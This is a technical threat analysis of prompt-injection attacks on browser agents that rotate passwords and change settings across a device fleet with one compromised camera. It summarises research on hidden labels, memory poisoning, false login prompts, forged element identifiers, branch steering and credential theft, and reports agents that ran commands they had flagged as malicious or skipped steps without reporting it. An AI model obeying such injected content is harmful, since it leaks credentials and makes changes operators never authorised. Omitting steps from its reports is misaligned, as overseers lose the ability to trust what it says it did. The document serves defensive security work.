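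| Accessibility labels | Agents that read the accessibility tree or HTML | Possibly a different label on the same button |
| Images | Agents that receive screenshots or picture files | The image, though perhaps not small changes to it |

Accessibility labels let a web developer give a button one name for display and another for screen readers. On a settings page, an attacker can use them to show a person "Cancel" while an agent that relies on the accessibility tree reads "Apply". An agent that compares the tree with a screenshot could catch the mismatch, but the attacker writes both labels and can make them match on the same false name.

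Hiding text is most useful when a person might see it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) hid instructions from ordinary readers of a document by writing them in white on a white background at the smallest font size. If only the agent visits a camera's web interface, visible text may work just as well.

An agent that views pages as screenshots doesn't see HTML comments or invisible elements, but it still sees messages displayed on the screen. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that use such messages, with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an e-mail client. The attacks appeared as pop-ups, chat messages or e-mails, depending on the site. Three LLMs judged by majority vote whether each agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it.

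In Browser Use, the researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Attacks succeeded in 73.7% to 100% of cases on the Amazon imitation and 30% to 50% on the e-mail client. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's own computer-use framework, where the highest attack success rate on any site was 51.3%. The malicious text was both on the screen and in the HTML, so the Browser Use results don't isolate the effect of images.

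Cao and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rates in Anthropic's framework partly to its built-in defences, but only some of their results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks much better in Anthropic's framework than in Browser Use on the shopping, travel and news sites. On the messaging service it did worse, with 46.2% of attacks succeeding in Anthropic's framework and 16.7% in Browser Use. The two frameworks also faced different malicious tasks, so the comparison is uncertain.

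In a smaller experiment in the paper, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the e-mail client attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to e-mails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the attacker's request fitted in. A malicious request to change a device setting would probably fit in similarly well if the agent's task were to change another setting.

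### Security agents that inspect hostile servers

Some security teams use LLM agents to examine servers that may be hostile. The agent looks for weaknesses by reading the server's responses, but the server's owner controls what those responses contain. An agent that visits a compromised device is in a similar position.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a security agent framework called CAI against servers of this kind. The first response looked ordinary, but a later page contained an instruction disguised as evidence of a vulnerability. The agent treated it as a finding, investigated it, and prepared a command that would have given the server's owner control of the machine running the agent. The researchers stopped the demonstration before the command ran.

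The attack succeeded against the unprotected system in 128 of 140 attempts (ten for each of 14 versions), taking about 20 seconds on average. In the demonstration, the framework had already marked the server's response as data, but according to Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, the model took the marking as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

After the researchers added several layers of protection, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. However, they had designed some of the filters around patterns in these same attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against new ones. The researchers call the protection fragile.

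Two differences limit how far the experiment's results apply to password rotation. The security agent could run commands on its own computer, whereas a browser agent may only be able to click and type. The security agent was also looking for vulnerabilities, which made a suspicious command seem relevant. A password-changing agent would have less reason to decode and run such a command, but it would still have good reason to follow a notice about passwords.

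Defenders have used the same weakness against attackers. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes an injection in the greeting that a remote-login service sends to anyone who connects. A network scanner collects the greeting and passes it to the attacking agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) also treats prompt injection as a defence against LLM-driven attacks. An attacker who controls a compromised device could likewise hide an injection in its greeting to target any agent whose tools collect the greeting.

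### Attacks that persist in memory

An ordinary injection loses its direct effect when the session ends and the software clears the context. Many agents, however, keep notes for later sessions. An agent that administers 200 devices might usefully record where each model hides its password form. If M_j is the agent's memory at the start of session j and C_j is the record of that session, the memory for the next session is

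M_{j+1} = F(M_j, C_j)

where F is the procedure that decides what to store. Text from a hostile page is part of C_j, so F can copy it into a memory that the agent later treats as its own experience.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zombie Agents* with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, using two common kinds of memory. A sliding window keeps recent material and discards the oldest. A retrieval memory stores many entries and brings back those most similar to the current task.

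To stay in a sliding window, the injection included an instruction to revisit the attacker's page before each action. Each visit put a fresh copy into the window, and the injection was still there after more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer material pushed them out. For retrieval memory, the researchers surrounded the instruction with sentences on many common subjects so that searches on unrelated tasks would find it. The database ended up with roughly 240 malicious copies, and about 23 of the top 50 results for a later task were malicious.

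The retrieval test used 300 rounds in which the agent visited the malicious site, far more visits than a camera gets from an agent that checks it four times a year. The sliding-window attack seems more plausible on a management network, where the agent can return to the camera at any time unless the operator limits each task to one device.

The attack's success also depended heavily on how the agent wrote its memories. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it wrote reflections on its experience, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Reflections and refined lessons both tended to leave out long injections as noise. A short false fact might survive better. For example, "This camera model keeps remote access under Diagnostics" is the kind of lesson an agent's memory should hold, and the agent would apply it to every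 uncompromised camera of the same model.

### Attacks that pass between agents

Even when developers divide a task among separate agents, as Mosciatti did for password rotation, an attacker who deceives one agent may reach the next through the messages the agents must exchange.

Lupinacci and colleagues compared three ways of delivering a malicious command to 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seventeen models ran the command in at least one trial when it came in the user's prompt. Five of them identified it as malicious but ran it anyway, which the researchers attributed to the urgent wording and the availability of a suitable tool. Fifteen ran it when it came from a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base. All 18 ran it when one agent read the document and passed the command to another. In the document attacks, the user still received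 a correct answer to the original question.

The 100% figure is the share of models that failed at least once, which can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt on each model, with up to three runs of each version, and called a model vulnerable if even one trial succeeded. The receiving agent's only role was to carry out what the first agent sent, so its obedience partly reflects the design, though many practical systems have an agent with that role.

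Syros and colleagues found a related problem in Agent-E. Its planning agent sends each step to a browsing agent, which reports back only success or failure. When text on a page took over the browsing agent, the planner could not see what the browsing agent was doing. With GPT-4o, Agent-E adopted the goal of adding an unauthorised collaborator to a code repository in four attacks, and completed all four. Browser Use, where one model plans and acts, completed two of four.

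In a password-rotation system, the agent that logs in to the camera might send the next agent the message "The device requires a recovery account before the password change." This is the first agent's good-faith summary of hostile text on the camera's page, and it contains none of the original text. The next agent may never have seen the camera's login page and has no way to tell that the requirement came from an attacker.

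### Current success rates and repeated attempts

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that prompt injection robustness improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other part of its agentic safety tests. According to The Decoder's report on the card, no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%.

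Outside tests give a less precise picture of OpenAI's and Google's models. Conartist's 21.35% for GPT-5.4 is recent but comes from a harder, multi-step attack, while the Gemini 2.5 results in *VPI-Bench* and *Zombie Agents* concern older models. These figures can't be used to rank the three companies because the tests differ in tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

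Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each scenario were one independent trial, attacks with a true success rate of 1% would still fail in all 129 about 27% of the time. The evidence is stronger if each scenario included many attempts. Anthropic has described an internal browser test in which an adaptive attacker tries and combines many known techniques. The Opus 5 result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so an operator who runs the model in another framework may not get the same protection. Testing with injected instructions also gives little evidence about whether the agent would believe a false status line.

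Even a 1% rate can matter to an operator, because the camera's attacker controls every page and can keep trying. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. A rotation that loads 12 pages could give the attacker all 12 attempts in one visit. At one attempt per quarterly visit, the same 12 attempts would take three years.

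Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested in a graphical interface with extended thinking. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 90% after 12 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

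The formula overestimates the chance of a successful attack because that chance varies from case to case. Attacks succeed early on some tasks and never on others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because an injection always works on one device page in a hundred and never works on the rest. Twelve attempts on a randomly chosen page would then have a 1% chance of at least one success, rather than the 11% the formula gives. An operator with one compromised camera doesn't know which kind of page the camera serves.

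Attackers benefit from learning from failed attempts. On OpenClaw with Qwen3.5-Plus, Conartist succeeded in 15.63% of cases at the first attempt, about 8% of the remaining cases at the second, and about 12.5% of those still remaining at the third. The drop after the first attempt is consistent with easy cases succeeding early. The later rise suggests that revision helped, although two retries are too few to establish a trend. The attacks cost only about USD 0.10 per case on OpenClaw.

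A failed attempt may also alert the operator. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, raises an alarm that ends the attack with probability d, and otherwise passes unnoticed. The chance of success within n attempts becomes

P = p / (p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)^n]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.01) and a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack (d = 0.05), the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts (n = 12). Further attempts cannot raise that chance above 17%. Without alarms, independent attempts would eventually succeed. Rong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often skipped suspicious steps without explaining why and carried on with the user's task. If the agent did this on the camera, the attempt would fail, but the morning report would not mention it, and the attacker could try again at the next rotation.

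## Credential theft

An administrator's agent may hold four kinds of secret: the device's current password, the device's new password, credentials for other devices, and the agent's own keys, such as the token that opens the vault. Rotating the password on a compromised camera sends it the first two, even if the agent makes no mistakes. To get the others, the attacker has to deceive the agent or benefit from the way the operator assigns passwords.

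| Secret | What a well-behaved agent gives the hostile device | What deception can add |
|---|---|---|
| Current password | The password, at login | Nothing more |
| New password | The password, when the agent submits the change | Nothing more |
| Credentials for other devices | None, unless devices share a password | Any that the agent can read or have software type for it |
| The agent's own keys | None | Any in the model's context or within reach of its tools |

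An attacker who already controls the camera gains little further control from its passwords, but they may be useful elsewhere. A device often stores only a hash of its password (a scrambled form used for checking), while a login form gives the attacker the readable text. The attacker can try that text on other devices or spot a pattern in it, such as a site name followed by the quarter. Rotating the password doesn't lock the attacker out, because the new one is entered into the same compromised camera. An operator who rotates passwords after a suspected leak may not expect this.

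### What each step of a rotation exposes

1. **The vault releases the current password.** If the password enters the model's context, the model's provider and the run's logs may keep copies. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, rate leaks through logs and screenshots as critical, since many engineers may have access to them.
2. **The agent opens the login page.** Nothing secret has left yet, though plain HTTP would expose whatever the agent sends next.
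3. **The agent logs in.** The camera receives the current password.
4. **The camera asks for another login.** Sending the same password again costs nothing. But if the page reports a wrong password, the agent may try last quarter's password, a site-wide default or other entries on its list, and every failed attempt gives the attacker another secret.
5. **The agent submits the change.** The camera receives the new password. It can reject that password under an invented rule and ask for another, which gives the attacker more examples of how the operator makes passwords.
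6. **The agent logs in again to check.** The camera already has this password.
7. **The vault saves the result.** The camera receives nothing.

Sharing one password across devices does the most damage. Suppose all 200 devices share an old password, and the operator is replacing it with a different one for each device. If the camera comes first on the list, the attacker receives a password that 199 other devices still accept, and the last of them won't get its new password for about eight and a half hours. If the camera comes last, the other devices have already stopped accepting the old password. But an attacker who was already on the camera at the previous rotation has had the shared password for three months.

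Giving every device the same new password is worse, because an attacker who captures it from one device can use it on each remaining device once the agent sets it there.

### Login prompts that ask for more

The best measurements of false login prompts come from ordinary websites. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who controls a page and the login form it leads to, but does not know the user's task, the model, or the agent's design or instructions.

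The researchers cloned 80 pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information sites. They added a pop-up to each page with a reason to log in, a login button and a close button. An LLM wrote the reason from a summary of the page. Two other LLMs then predicted what an agent would do, and one of them was reminded to distrust suspicious instructions on the page. The attack kept the reason if both predicted a move towards the login button, and revised it otherwise.

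The agents carried out 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, with a limit of five steps. The researchers gave the agents synthetic sensitive information about the user in the background to each task. An attack succeeded only if the agent clicked the login button and entered some of this information in the attacker's form.

In Browser Use, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and gave up the information in 86%. Each of the 80 pages worked against every model at least once in nine attempts. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to finish the form once they had started. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes left it incomplete or went back to the user's task, so their lower rates aren't evidence that they recognised the trap.

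With GPT-4o in three agent systems (Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern), the attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89% and averaged 79%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the component that validates progress in Skyvern may help the attack, because Skyvern keeps working through a login step once it has accepted that step. They also report that defences in the task instructions, the system prompt and the supervision of actions reduced leaks but did not eliminate them, though they give no rates.

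A login prompt on the camera gains the attacker nothing by itself, since the agent has to log in anyway. The LoginTrap results are more relevant to a prompt for a different secret, such as the site's recovery password or the login for the network controller. An agent rotating passwords may find that request more natural than an agent comparing hotel prices finds a login prompt. But the agent can only enter secrets it has, and while the LoginTrap agents already had the user's data, an agent whose vault releases one password at a time would have only the camera's password.

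### Checking the destination

An agent could protect other devices' passwords by checking where it is about to send them. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this, using 15 fictional services in a sandbox. Each phishing case has a legitimate counterpart, so the benchmark measures both leaks and logins that the agent wrongly refuses.

In the 512 directed cases, the user gave the agent an address and asked it to log in. In the 256 autonomous cases, the agent sorted an inbox while holding a vault of synthetic passwords, identity records, and financial and medical details. The phishing cases used eight warning signs, including misspelled domains, a bare IP address, plain HTTP and a certificate warning.

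The researchers also compared five levels of guidance: none, general advice to act safely, an instruction to compare the page's domain with the official one, a tool that makes the comparison, and a policy that vault data may go only to an account's official domain. The directed setting included all but the vault policy. In that setting, the agents leaked data in the following shares of phishing cases.

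| Model | No guidance | General advice | Instruction to compare domains | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
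| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 39.1% |

General advice made little difference. The instruction to compare domains helped much more, partly because the researchers supplied the official domain along with it.

Plain HTTP caused most of the leaks that remained in the stronger models. At every level of guidance in this setting, agents leaked data in 81.2% to 93.8% of cases where the hostname was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents compared the hostname and ignored the type of connection. One phishing case in eight used plain HTTP, so an agent that always missed this warning sign but caught every other would leak in 12.5% of cases, which is almost exactly the rate for both Claude models.

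Much of a device fleet would look like phishing by these standards, because administrators often reach devices at an IP address, over plain HTTP or past a certificate warning. An agent that refuses such addresses leaves many passwords unchanged, and one that accepts them can no longer use these signs to detect phishing. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to vet the address first, its leak rate in the benchmark fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the share of legitimate logins it failed to complete rose from zero to 46.9%. At that rate, it would fail to log in to about 94 of the 200 devices.

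The autonomous setting showed the same trade-off. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 1.8% of phishing cases but left 88.3% of the legitimate ones undone. In a third setting, the phishing message concerned a genuine task that the agent could complete at the service's real address. The best model, GPT-5-mini, completed the task there without leaking credentials in 27.7% of cases. Operators can therefore expect that a person will have to handle most credential rotations that the agent refuses.

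None of these checks protects the camera's own password. The benchmark treats an official hostname with valid HTTPS as an authorised destination. A compromised camera can have both, so an agent with a perfect score would still log in. In the benchmark's tests, after logging in on a phishing page, agents went on to fill in a second page that asked for identity and financial details. A compromised camera could make a similar request after the expected login.

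### Secrets in password fields and other pages

An agent may also be able to read secrets that nobody gave it, such as saved passwords that the browser fills in. The browser shows dots on the screen, but the page still contains the text. *Mind the Web* describes an attack in which injected instructions sent an agent called Do Browser to a Facebook login form that the browser had filled in. The agent unmasked the password and sent it to the attacker's server.

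In a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner typed text into password fields and asked each agent what it was. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome both read the masked text. The researchers point out that the cross-origin theft they demonstrated in Atlas could therefore extend to passwords in some cases. They also showed that a page can steal from a frame embedded in it, and that a hostile frame can steal from the page around it.

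When the researchers told the agents to do what a page said, only Atlas complied, while Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused. The three that refused could still read content from other origins, so their protection against this kind of theft depended on the model continuing to refuse. The researchers didn't try sophisticated injections. Claude for Chrome could also run code in a frame from another origin when the user asked, which would make a successful injection more serious.

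According to the University of Washington, Perplexity and OpenAI declined the researchers' report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI declined, according to the paper, because the researchers had no full end-to-end injection. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser and the most limited. Its agent received only the text of a page that the user chose to summarise, so it couldn't have rotated a password. A later paper, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), used a purpose-built benchmark and also concluded that the protection in ordinary browsers doesn't prevent unauthorised data flows between origins.

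LayerX, a browser security company, showed how an attacker can get an agent to fetch a secret from another page. Its researchers built a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent was acting as if the usual rules didn't apply, the last step told it to open a link and copy the contents of a text box. The link redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in, and the text box contained login credentials. All six products tested copied the credentials and passed them on: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and the Claude extension for Chrome.

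LayerX describes one demonstration, which used a harmless plaintext file, so the result shows that the attack was possible in each product but not how often it works. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that, according to LayerX, OpenAI had fixed the problem and Anthropic's patch had failed. On a management network, a compromised camera could send the agent to a router page that displays the Wi-Fi password, if the agent was still logged in there. Logging out after each device would prevent this.

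### Hidden passwords that the agent can still use

A model can use a password in the wrong place even if the password is kept out of its context. Browser Use lets the operator give each secret a name. The model sees only the name, which it writes as a placeholder wherever the secret is to be entered. The software substitutes the real value just before typing.

In 2025, Mudryi and colleagues exploited this by planting an injection in an issue on a code-hosting site and asking an agent running GPT-4o to read it. The injection contained instructions to visit the attacker's site and submit the agent's placeholders there. Because the software replaces placeholders with real values, the attacker could obtain passwords that had never been given to the model. The researchers rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

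Browser Use also had a list of allowed domains, but the code that checked addresses against it misread some of them. An attacker could write an address that passed the check but led to a destination not on the list, such as a service on the agent's own machine. This flaw, CVE-2025-47241, received a severity score of 9.3, and the developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

Even a correct list of allowed domains would be too broad for the fleet, because it would have to include all 200 devices. The agent could still type the router's password into the camera's page. To prevent this, the software has to restrict each password to the device it belongs to.

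### Credential tools that bind a password to an origin

A credential tool can store an origin with each password and fill the password in only at that origin. The check runs in code, so persuasive text on a page can't change its result. If a compromised camera's page asks for the router's password, the tool won't fill it in because the page's origin doesn't match the stored one.

The password manager 1Password has built a tool of this kind for browser agents. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, the user sees which login the agent wants and why, and approves it with a biometric check. 1Password then sends the secret through an encrypted channel to its browser extension. 1Password says that Claude stops reading the page during this step and that the login form is gone when it resumes. The approval covers only the items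 the user selected and ends with the session.

All this works correctly on the compromised camera, but the attacker still receives the password. 1Password acknowledges in its advice on clickjacking that an attacker can get at a filled login only by also compromising the page that matches it, as the attacker on the camera has done.

By default, 1Password matches domains loosely, so it can suggest a login saved for one subdomain on another. If an operator names devices camera17.example.com and router.example.com, a rule like this could offer the router's password on the camera's page. A tool that ignores port numbers has a similar problem when several devices share one address. Matching the full origin avoids both problems and would also prevent a password saved for HTTPS from being sent over plain HTTP.

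Matching an IP address is weaker still, because a compromised camera on the same network may be able to spoof the router's address. The tool could not detect this over plain HTTP, but over HTTPS it could compare the router's certificate with a saved copy.

The tool has to generate the new password as well as fill in the old one, or the model will see the replacement. After receiving a password, a hostile device can also display it on the next page, where the model reads it. The Next Web reports that 1Password checks whether the page exposes secrets after filling, but a device could wait or disguise the text. The attacker gains little, since the device already has the password, though a copy may end up in the logs. Biometric approval for each device is impractical when there are 200 to process overnight, so the operator would need to approve the batch in advance and rely on the matching rule.

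### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so its appearance signals a theft. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, place honeytokens in the model's context and keep the real credentials in a store that only the tool software reads. If an injection causes the model to reveal a password, the password is fake, and a filter on the model's output can recognise it.

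The method weakens if real credentials are visible too. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k honeytokens, and the attacker takes one at random. If the filter misses a leaked honeytoken with probability β, the chance of detection is

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

If the other 199 passwords are visible and the filter is perfect (β = 0), 20 honeytokens give about a 9% chance of triggering the filter. Raising that chance to 50% would take 199 honeytokens. An attacker who copies the entire list would trigger the filter, but this helps the operator only if the filter blocks the message or the operator changes the passwords quickly.

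The formula also assumes that the attacker can't distinguish real credentials from fakes. Chauhan and Revankar warn that clues to what a credential is for can defeat the method. A device list provides such clues because it shows an address beside each password. An attacker who wants the router's password can ask for it by address, so a convincing fake entry needs a fake device at its address.

Their method also excludes credentials that a model passes to a tool as arguments, which is how a browser agent may type a password into a form. A filter for this setting would have to check what the agent types as well as its written answers. A honeytoken also cannot reveal that the camera has collected its own password, because the agent has to send the real one.

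Giving each device a unique password can also help the operator trace a leak. After the operator changes the camera's password, nobody has a good reason to try the old one on another device. If a decoy device checks login attempts against retired passwords and finds the camera's old one, the match suggests that the password leaked from the camera.

### Expected losses across 200 devices

An ordinary login to the compromised camera exposes all 200 devices if they share a password, and only the camera if each device has its own.

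Deception changes the second figure if the agent can read more than the camera's password. Suppose it can read all 200, and the attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over during the visit and extracting everything. The expected number of other credentials lost is

0.01 × 199 = 1.99

The average loss is 1.99 credentials per visit, but the attacker gets no other credentials in 99 visits out of 100 and 199 in the remaining one. Over four quarterly visits with independent chances, the probability of at least one takeover is about 3.9%. The expected loss over those visits is 4 × 1.99, or about 8.0 credentials, because a second takeover would yield newly rotated passwords.

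The operator can reduce the loss by limiting what the agent can read, without making the model any harder to deceive.

| Arrangement | Devices exposed by an ordinary login | Expected further credentials lost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| One shared password | 200 | None left to lose |
| Unique passwords, all readable | 1 | 1.99 |
| Unique passwords, released one at a time but kept in context | 1 | 0.995 on average |
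| Unique passwords, 20 readable per session | 1 | 0.19 |
| Unique passwords, each bound to its own device by a credential tool | 1 | 0 if the tool works |

The middle row assumes that the camera's place on the list is random. On average, the agent has visited 99.5 devices before it reaches the camera, and the new passwords for those devices are still in its context. Starting a fresh session for each device removes these passwords from the context.

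The 1% is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Anthropic found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3% if the scenarios are independent. At that rate, the expected loss with all passwords readable is about 4.6. At LoginTrap's 86% rate, it would be about 171, but that rate comes from older models and from agents that already had the data in their context.

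The agent's own credentials can undo these limits. If a takeover gives the attacker a vault token that opens all 200 entries, the expected loss returns to 1.99, even if the model's context contained only the camera's password. Releasing one password per session helps only if the agent's token cannot open the other entries.

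## Unauthorised and misdirected configuration changes

An attacker can exploit a browser agent without learning any passwords, because the agent uses its own logins to change settings. Each change combines a device, a setting and a new value. An operator who asks the agent to switch off remote access on router 12 authorises only that combination.

An unauthorised change is one nobody requested, such as adding an administrator account to a router. A misdirected change starts from a real request, but a deceptive page leads the agent to change the wrong device or setting, or enter the wrong value. For example, an agent asked to switch off remote access on router 12 might switch off that router's firewall instead, or switch off remote access on router 21. A reviewer can find an unauthorised change by comparing the agent's actions with the task. A misdirected change is harder to find that way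 because the deceived agent logs "remote access switched off", which matches the request.

### How a page produces the wrong change

The simplest method is to swap two labels. If the attacker puts the label "Remote access" beside the firewall's switch, an agent told to turn off remote access will turn off the firewall instead. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar swap on a security team's dashboard. A program exchanged the images of two buttons in the screenshot before the model received it, so when the model chose "Acknowledge Alert", the click landed on "Admin: Reset Credentials". In that attack, the agent's software was compromised but the real screen stayed correct, so a separate checker that examined the real button could block the click. On a compromised router, the real screen shows the false label, so the same checker would judge the button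 harmless.

An attacker can alter the default values in a web form so that the agent submits changes it didn't intend. A form usually sends every field it contains, including those the agent never touched. For example, the attacker can fill in a different DNS server (the machine that turns names into addresses) far down the page, and the agent submits it when saving another setting. The agent's record then shows only the edit it intended, not the DNS change.

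An injection can invent a prerequisite for the user's task, so that the agent makes an unauthorised change as part of the job. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares how often models attempted a forbidden action when an injection requested it bluntly and when the injection presented it as necessary for the user's task. The task-related version raised the rate from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. The rate fell in one case, for a Latin American model tested in Spanish. In a separate set of 27 models, the task-related version worked on an average of 60% of attempts against the 12 cheaper models and 19% against the 15 flagships. These were single-turn tests in a sandbox, with tools such as payments rather than device settings. Still, an operator who picks a cheap model to handle 200 devices should expect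 invented prerequisites to succeed more often.

A compromised device can misdirect an agent by displaying a false current state, even if the agent accepts no instructions from pages. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. One model writes the whole plan before it sees any page, with branches for the different things the screen might show. A second model reports what the screen shows, and ordinary code picks the matching branch. Text on a page can't add a step to the plan, but a false observation can still select the wrong branch, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, if a router plan includes the branch "if the firmware is older than version 5, restore the factory settings first", an attacker can trigger a factory reset by displaying an old version number.

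*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) tested attacks that give agents false observations during tasks such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to clinical doses. The attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 configurations against an ordinary agent that chooses each action after reading the screen, and in 65 of 74 against one that fixes its plan in advance, so planning ahead gave almost no protection. The attacker in these tests controlled only parts of a page, such as reviews and advertisements.

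### Why the attacker would not simply change the setting

An attacker who controls a camera's firmware has little reason to trick the agent into changing that camera's settings, so a threat model shouldn't count such changes as a danger of using an agent. The agent adds to the danger in four other situations.

The agent also administers other devices. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy in terms of a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and a resource it may access. For the camera and the router, the definition becomes

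(camera, router) ∉ R, but (agent, router) ∈ R

In the paper, the party without permission is a logged-in user who asks the agent for something, such as other employees' salaries. The compromised camera isn't a user at all, so the agent has even less reason to act for it, but it may do so without noticing. For example, if the operator asks the agent to give every device the existing cameras' DNS server, and the agent reads that setting from the compromised camera, it copies the attacker's server to the other 199 devices.

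The attacker may control only the device's web front end and lack the authority to change the configuration. The agent supplies that authority when it logs in. A script on the page can then often send its own requests in the agent's session, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. An attacker who can only place text on an otherwise genuine page can't run such a script and has to deceive the model instead.

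Some settings need an operator's approval or come from a central controller. A compromised access point can change its own radio settings, but the controller may overwrite them within minutes. A lasting change must be made on the controller, where the agent may be logged in and able to approve requests.

In the router's log, the agent's change looks like a legitimate administrator's because it comes from the usual account and address at the time of a scheduled run. An investigator will therefore probably look for a mistake before an intruder. This also gives an attacker who could use a script a reason to deceive the agent instead. A scripted request has no matching click in the agent's record, while a misdirected click appears there with the model's explanation of why it was needed.

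### Forged element identifiers

An attacker can make an agent press the wrong button even on a page where every real button has its correct name, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

The attack exploits the way many browser agents simplify a page. The agent's software strips out the markup and gives the model a list of the remaining elements, each with a short identifier. It also keeps a table that links each identifier to the real element. To press a button, the model outputs the button's identifier, and the software clicks the matching element.

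In the demonstration, the attacker posted a product review containing text that looked like another line of the list. The line described a "Read More" button but used the identifier of the shop's real "Buy Now" button. The user had asked for a summary of the reviews. To read the rest of the review, the model gave the identifier shown beside "Read More", and the software clicked "Buy Now". The attacker had not changed the real buttons or the lookup table, and the model was still working on the user's task.

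The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, on Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse, and on the open-source agent Nanobrowser. All three numbered the elements in order, so the attacker could predict the identifier. Antigravity also listed each element's position on the screen, but the researchers could forge that too. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click without showing which element it would click or why. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it used random identifiers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports on their products, while Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of writing.

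Choi and colleagues also tested six models without the software of a complete agent. The attack with a forged identifier succeeded against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini every time, Gemini 3 Flash in 93% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 33%. Random identifiers reduced all six rates to zero unless the attacker guessed the right one. GPT-5.2 still accepted the forged line in 20% to 53% of cases when the researchers used the wrong kinds of brackets or other punctuation, so removing a few special characters from a page isn't enough to prevent the attack.

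A further test compared forged data with ordinary injected instructions, using a GPT-5.2 agent that handled office tasks such as e-mail and banking. Injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely used injection detector, detected none of the 108. Only the strictest defence, which tracked where every piece of data came from and limited its use, stopped them all. The agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks with that defence and 86.5% without it. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

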